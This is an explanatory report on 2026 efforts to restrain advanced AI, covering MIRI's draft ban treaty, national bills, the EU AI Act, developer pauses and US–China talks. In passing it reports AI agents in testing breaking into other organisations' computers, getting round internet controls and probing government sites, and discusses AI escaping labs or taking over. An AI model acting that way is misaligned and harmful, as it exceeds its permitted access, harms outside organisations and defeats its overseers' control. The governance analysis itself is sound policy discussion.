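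The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a ban on building superintelligence because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on each. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. ControlAI, led by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the two MAGIC proposals, also campaigns for a ban.

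| Design | What the agency may do | Who builds the most capable AI | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Audit, test and restrict other developers' systems | Companies and states | Inspectors recognise danger in time |
| Single laboratory | Develop advanced AI and stop everyone else | The agency | The laboratory stays safe and under control |
| Ban | Limit training, chips and research | Nobody | Nobody cheats or finds a way round the limits |

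### Who would run the MIRI agreement

Under Article III, the United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could later admit other members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each Council member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate monitoring and define the rules in detail. Any country could join the agreement, but amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, without the approval of the other countries in the agreement.

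Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. It is more realistic than Baruch's 1946 attempt to abolish the veto. The veto would stop either government from relaxing or tightening the ban alone. The head of the Technical Body could change a limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

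### Ceilings on training

Article II defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Article IV limits compute, which people can measure in advance. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic calculation.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
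| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer must report it first, use only approved techniques and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The ban's compute threshold is lower than what leading developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded the threshold. People could keep using these models, many of which can't be withdrawn because their developers have published them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

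Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses because they do not know how much compute a dangerous model would need. They set the numbers low because they consider it far worse to set the ceiling too high than too low. The Technical Body could allow larger runs for purposes such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars.

### Registering and watching the chips

Rules on training would not work if developers could train in secret, so Articles V to VII regulate AI chips. The draft counts chips by their equivalent in H100s, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which together cost about US$500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a registered building under international monitoring. They would still own the chips and could use them for permitted work.

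Governments would have 120 days to find all these clusters and move them into registered sites. They would have to update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres would be easy to find because they need as much electricity as a small city. Clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are much harder to find. Registering clusters of about 16 chips would take until the second year, according to an estimate in an appendix to the draft, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic.

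New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered site. The Council could also limit yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave.

Inspectors would next have to check what the chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results. Another promising method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables would let a company serve customers but not train a large new model. MIRI was still studying this method in July 2026. If inspectors could not verify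 what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models probably could not do much to help build a superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then. If they can now do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues say would be much harder and more invasive.

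### Limits on research

Developers can also make AI more capable with better methods, so Article VIII restricts research. It covers the design of faster AI chips, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and work that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The Technical Body would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. Member countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on a specific use of AI, such as finding new drugs, could continue.

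Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to enforce these rules at home. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge, so monitoring a few hundred specialists would not stop an outsider with a new idea.

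Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear weapons information secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that wanted to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. A ban on AI research would affect many more people and raise the same question.

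### States that stay out or leave

The draft encourages countries to join by letting members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while chip exports to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Non-members could still rent computing time in a member country, where inspectors would monitor its use.

If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft treats force as a last resort and requires it to be proportionate and to end when the threat does. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack.

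A member could leave the MIRI agreement with 12 months' notice under Article XV, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip factories. It would still face attack if it later tried to build a superintelligence. The right to leave is therefore mostly formal for any country that wants to go on developing AI. North Korea, by contrast, kept its nuclear plants when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

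### How the ban could end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the ban. Researchers would need years of success in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. A single project under global monitoring would then proceed cautiously. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power.

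These conditions appear in the commentary, not in the treaty's articles. The treaty has no end date, and the Council could change it only by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban in force no matter how good the evidence became.

The evidence would also be difficult to collect. Researchers could test their methods on permitted models, but those tests might not show whether the methods work on a superintelligence. The eventual globally monitored project would resemble MAGIC and concentrate power in the same way. The ban would delay the choice of whether to accept this, giving people more time to prepare.

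### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

A fixed compute ceiling restrains developers less and less as training methods improve. If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years a run at the ceiling achieves what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start. At 6 times a year, the factor is 216.

More efficient training also helps people with unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes it impractical to break the ban with them. As efficiency improves, the same chips could produce an equally capable model much sooner.

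| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute that a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Ceiling needed to cancel the gain | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | About 2 hours |

In the second and third rows, the ceiling would have to fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft now requires no oversight. Governments would then have to supervise many small projects or lower the limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

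The draft uses a figure of a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Two newer estimates appeared within weeks of the draft. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They found that efficiency was improving faster than earlier work had estimated, but their result was broadly consistent with that work.

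MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest amount of compute that had reached each capability level fell. The median rate was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The author expected a roughly 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would lie between 2 and 200. A commenter on the full post considered the estimate too high.

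Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that efficiency improves severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions could alter some estimates nearly tenfold. Much of the gain may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

All these estimates measure how efficiently developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached, so they are a better guide to what a smuggler with 16 chips could copy than to whether a training run at the ceiling would produce something new. They also come from years when thousands of people were free to do research and had plenty of chips for experiments, so progress under a ban would be slower.

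Scher and colleagues rely mainly on the research restrictions to solve this problem, but they also set a low initial ceiling to leave a margin. Larger permitted runs could use only approved techniques, and the restrictions also cover methods of preparing data. The Technical Body would test the resulting models and lower the ceiling if they became too capable.

These measures could work for a few years, but a halt of several decades requires research to stop almost completely. If secret or accidental discoveries improved efficiency by 50 per cent a year, training would be about 58 times as efficient after ten years. Even at 10 per cent a year, it would be about 17 times as efficient after thirty. A single breakthrough could also use up the margin without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about 7 times as efficient, according to an estimate that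 Scher and colleagues cite. If the Technical Body wanted to lower the ceiling in response, either the United States or China could veto the change after thirty days.

### Defection and secret projects

A government might sign and then decide it would gain more by racing. Scher and colleagues reply that everybody would lose a race to superintelligence, so leaders who understood the danger would not want to win it. This argument is persuasive if both governments are frightened and each believes the other is too, as in a trust dilemma, but it would not persuade a government that thinks it can control what it builds. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

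A pause that covered fewer countries would provide less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, so that each side could see how the other behaved before giving up anything important.

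Secret projects are a harder problem because some clusters are both small enough to hide and large enough to matter. With 1,000 H100s, a developer could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days, and according to the draft, inspectors might not be able to find a cluster of that size. The chips might already be available, since smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

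However, a violator could break the ceiling without being able to build a superintelligence. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and leading companies had already trained models on that scale before the draft appeared. Using existing methods, a violator would mostly repeat what others had done. The danger would come from combining a secret cluster with secret research into better methods.

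The draft's defences include sales records, satellite images, interviews and asylum for people who report violations. Article X also allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But these visits need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. The refusal would look suspicious, but the other government would have to decide how much to risk in response without proof of a violation.

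### Enforcement by force

Bombing a data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues think a clear threat would make attacks less likely, and they point to earlier operations against nuclear programmes, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese strike on one in Texas, would be far riskier.

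The attacker might also be wrong, as the United States and its allies were when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Under Article XII, the Council would normally review an attack after it happened. If the United States or China were the attacker, it could veto any finding against itself. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one.

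*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats between states, with no authority above them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

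In the game of the two developers, a developer gets 8 if both wait and 10 if it rushes alone. Suppose its rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and leaves the lone rusher with 4. Rushing alone is then worth 10 − 6*s* on average, which is less than 8 if *s* is greater than one third. Sabotage can therefore discourage a developer from rushing while its rival waits, even if it fails more often than it succeeds.

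The threat has the considerable advantage of needing no treaty, inspectors or shared beliefs about safety. But each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and recognise when they have gone too far. AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly marks a bid for domination. A government might therefore strike too early, or wait until a rival had copied its model to places that nobody could bomb. In April 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a post on the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

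This kind of deterrence also protects countries from one another more than it protects people from AI. Rivals might tolerate each other's slow, roughly equal progress until one of them lost control of its AI. The MIRI draft includes many of the same threats but ties them to published limits, so a government would at least know what to avoid.

### Lost benefits and abuse of the agency

Scher and colleagues accept that a ban would sacrifice benefits from better AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They argue that people could still use today's models and develop AI for particular purposes. That would preserve much of the present value of AI, but nobody knows how many discoveries would have depended on more general systems. If the halt lasted for decades, some people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

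They argue that governments accept much stricter precautions against far smaller risks than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The argument is strong for someone who believes the 10 per cent figure and expects the ban to remove most of the risk. It is weaker for someone who thinks the ban would be evaded, provoke a war or become permanent, as Bostrom fears worldwide moratoriums might.

An agency that tracks researchers and controls the world's large computers could also help a tyrant. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because a safe superintelligence in private hands might give one to ten people control over everyone else. A ban is safer in this respect than a single laboratory, because the agency would not build a superintelligence and so could never have that kind of power.

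But the comparison with an uncontrolled race does not justify every feature of the draft. American and Chinese inspectors would have supervised access to the training code and data of companies in every member country. They could refuse to approve a foreign competitor's project, and that company's government would have no vote on the Council. Inspectors may not take data away, but they would remember what they had seen. A larger Council would give other countries more protection, but it would also give more members a veto.

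### Campaigns and bills for a ban

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The statement has no legal force, but within a year *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States.

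ControlAI drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill followed a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. It would ban any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade human authorities. The government could monitor and restrict "precursors", or resources that might contribute to such a system, and would have to seek an international ban.

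More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government said this was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date of the bill's second reading, its first full debate. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and without the government's support this one is unlikely to go much further.

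Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter law in the United States that same September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that offenders could face 20 years in prison and that the law could force companies to dissolve. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built abroad.

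Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the American bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and President Trump has resisted stronger federal oversight. As of early October 2026, neither country had passed its bill.

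The two bills and the MIRI draft also define superintelligence differently. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the American bill includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the MIRI draft describes a machine able to destroy humanity. Some developers might argue that their systems were approaching the first standard but were far below the second. A court would also need a way to decide whether a model was covered before it existed, which is why the MIRI draft uses compute.

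A British ban would not bind the American and Chinese companies that do most of the leading work. The American bill would bind many of them, but without an international agreement, the United States would be pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would then catch up in about six months.

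## What governments and developers do themselves

AI developers currently answer to the governments of the places where they work and sell, and otherwise set rules for themselves. Both kinds of restraint grew in the second half of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has some of the strongest legal powers over developers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

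So far the AI Office has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitor their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had advised it to ask. On 6 November it sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

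According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained these questions to journalists in Lisbon. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which is a serious weakness in any system that depends on companies to report their own incidents.

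In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found a breach or fined anyone.

It may not have the power to do so in these cases. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers dispute whether it applies to the summer's incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents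 could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The dispute matters because a superintelligence might escape from a laboratory before its developer tried to sell it. On the official's interpretation, the Act would apply only after the model had escaped. The Act could still be used to punish a company for a break-in at another company, but by then it could be too late to stop an AI capable of taking over the world.

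The fine may also be too small. Suppose a company has yearly sales of US$50 billion, so the largest possible fine is US$1.5 billion. If the company expected a few months' lead over its rivals to bring in an extra US$5 billion, the fine would not deter it even if the Commission were certain to impose it. Withdrawal from the market is a stronger threat. If a quarter of the company's sales were in Europe, a complete withdrawal would cost it US$12.5 billion in sales a year.

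President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings by the Commission could worsen relations with the United States. It can also do little about a model that a company trains in California or Hangzhou and never offers to Europeans.

### American laws and the White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, although most of the leading developers are based there. Common Dreams described two bipartisan attempts to pass one. The Frontier Act, proposed in July, would require the largest developers to be open about their work, accept independent evaluation and report serious safety incidents promptly. A stronger Senate bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of an unsafe model.

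In September the Speaker of the House sent its members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to keep them in Washington to work on AI. Common Dreams expected no legislation before the new Congress met in January 2027.

Some states have passed their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. Illinois now requires audits of AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A compulsory audit is stronger than a request for information because someone outside the company checks its answers. But audits happen only from time to time, and an AI agent can break out of a test and attack another company within days. States also cannot make an agreement with China, and Congress could override their laws with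 a weaker federal one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the industry but is much weaker. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

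The accord could still be useful, because an auditor might find a fault that a company had missed, and a company that dismissed its auditor would attract attention. But a developer that broke its promise would lose only some of its reputation, so the accord barely changes the payoffs in the two-developer game. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

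### What the developers stopped, and for how long

In those months, OpenAI and Anthropic restrained themselves more than the law required. They mainly paused *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model tries many tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success.

| Developer | What came before the pause | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
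| OpenAI | The same attack, and concern about the hacking abilities of its next model | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | A review found that its models had broken into three organisations | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | On 20 September an agent in training got round internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date announced |

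OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of the September pause differ. Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that contacted a chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had enough additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its operators' limits in tests.

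These pauses are evidence that AI developers can restrain themselves. A company in an expensive race stopped some of its most valuable work without a government order. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back when they see enough danger, and the summer's incidents may have raised both companies' estimates of that danger at about the same time.

But the pauses followed incidents that were already over. In July, according to Common Dreams, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until Hugging Face raised the alarm. If those agents had done irreversible damage, a pause in August would have come too late to prevent it. The August pauses were also short. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later.

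### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked AI companies to start improving their models more slowly before the next incident, so that safety work could keep up. He had previously hoped that companies would compete to be the safest, but now wrote that this was not enough. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

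ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps:

1. Developers admit outside evaluators, who work inside the company.
2. The industry coordinates how fast it advances.
3. Countries cooperate on the same aim.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. It promised evaluators permanent access like an employee's, as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* describes. Ordinary outside testers see a finished model for a limited time, while an embedded evaluator could also see how the developer trains its models, which warnings its staff raise and whether managers act on them. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the essay, though other chief executives were less supportive.

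Embedded evaluators could make the second step easier. In the game of the two developers, suppose that fear of a catastrophe has cut the payoff for rushing alone from 10 to 7. If a developer thinks its rival will rush with probability *r*, its average payoff is 8 − 6*r* for waiting and 7 − 3*r* for rushing, so waiting is better only if *r* is below one third. A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to rush as to wait will therefore rush, even though both would prefer that both wait. If evaluators could show it that the rival was waiting, it would wait too.

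For this to work, evaluators would have to tell the other developer something about their host company's progress, which companies guard closely. Every company that could win the race, including those in China, would also need evaluators. An evaluator can report a company that is rushing, but neither Anthropic's promise nor OpenAI's gives anyone else the power to stop the work. Companies that agree to slow down together may also need a government's permission, because such agreements usually raise concerns under competition law.

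Anthropic's record is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

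The change is easy to defend by the logic of the game, in which a developer's worst outcome is to wait alone. In his essay, Amodei asks for everyone to slow down, which is consistent with this reasoning. But a company that waits only when it is well ahead will not wait in a close race, when waiting matters most. Anthropic dropped the old pledge by rewriting a document, and it could drop the new one about evaluators in the same way.

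### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that leading companies want regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford it. The Indian Express considers the suspicion worth attention, and it is plausible partly because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's sales. If audits and safety staff cost every developer US$20 million a year, compliance would take 0.04 per cent of sales at a company with annual sales of US$50 billion and 20 per cent at one with sales of US$100 million.

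A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading developers in a second way. If every developer had to improve its models at the same modest rate, the companies in front would stay there. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their customers while spending less to compete.

Lawmakers can deal with much of the first problem by exempting small developers. The Frontier Act would focus on the largest developers and the most advanced models, so a start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model has little reason to fear it. The second problem is harder, because any rule strict enough to slow the race would limit challengers as well as leaders. That is a reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe. In July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the American government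 to regulate AI and slow it down. Few of them would gain as much as their employers from keeping competitors out.

### The United Nations and the Finnish statement

The United Nations has two bodies that work on AI, neither of which can give orders to a state or a developer. The General Assembly provided for both in its Global Digital Compact of 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on what researchers know and do not know about the technology. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where countries discuss what to do about it.

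On 21 September 2026 the scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The same day, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint statement on controlling advanced AI. Its supporters include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The Indian Express reports that 20 countries and the European Union support it, while Aguirre puts the total at 22 countries.

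The statement says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It asks developers to test their systems before release and admit independent evaluators, and governments to agree on common safety standards. It also suggests that UN members build on existing efforts while exploring a new international institution. It thus comes closer to external guidance than anything else these governments have endorsed, but it does not describe the institution's functions or powers.

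The United States, China and India did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most because their companies do most of the leading AI work. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that he would not stifle AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution.

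The supporters of the statement could still act without them by setting conditions for access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A group that includes the EU, Canada and Singapore has many customers developers would not want to lose. If its members applied the same requirements, a company would find it harder to play one country off against another. Shared requirements would give them some influence over products but, as with the AI Act, much less over what happens in a laboratory before a product goes on sale.

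The UN's experience with computer security suggests that voluntary norms will not be enough. A group of government experts first met on the subject in 2004. In 2015 it set out 11 norms of responsible behaviour, which the General Assembly endorsed, and a permanent forum eventually followed. Two decades after the first meeting, the norms are still voluntary, and attackers still target hospitals, power grids and similar systems. The article in The Indian Express therefore proposes making a few rules for AI compulsory from the start. Developers would submit models above a certain size to independent tests, announce large training runs in advance, report serious incidents to an international registry and show that they could shut down a system that behaved dangerously.

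These rules would be useful, and most resemble parts of the MIRI draft treaty without its ban. They would also need the consent of the states that did not sign.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also begun bilateral talks. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which otherwise differ little.

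The first session had already taken place earlier that week, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry confirmed this in 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

The incident channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first thinks the intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental. Suppose too that Washington would send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents and a false one as cover for 20 per cent of attacks. A warning would then lower the chance that the intrusion is deliberate from 50 per cent to 18 per cent, while the absence of one would raise it to 89 per cent.

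With these invented numbers, an American warning through the channel would reassure China, while silence would alarm it. Silence would therefore be dangerous if the Americans had not noticed what the agents were doing, or if the two countries disagreed about what counted as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

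In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold. He suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country might be enough. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, neither country would have to report an agent that had escaped but not yet done much damage, though a warning at that stage could be the most valuable.

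*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, said China and the US would use the next session to discuss how to classify risks and what counts as a serious loss of control. They would also settle how quickly to report an incident, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

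Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

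The two governments had promised to hold the next session of the dialogue by the end of November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, said they had set it for 27 November. There appears to be no public report that it took place, and the governments had not announced any rule for the incident channel by early December.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, see value in regular contact before an emergency. Both could be right, since officials who know one another may handle an accident better, but a hotline does not slow the two countries' competition to develop AI.

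### Speed, reach and enforcement

All these measures are newer and weaker than the treaties and agencies that advocates of external guidance want.

| Measure | Who it covers | What a violator risks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A fine, or removal from the market | Questions only; formal proceedings possible by January |
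| White House Accord | Six American companies | Loss of reputation | Signed, but voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Loss of reputation | Promised by both companies |
| Finnish statement | About 20 countries and the EU | Nothing specified | The new institution is only a suggestion |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Nothing specified | No published rules for reporting incidents |

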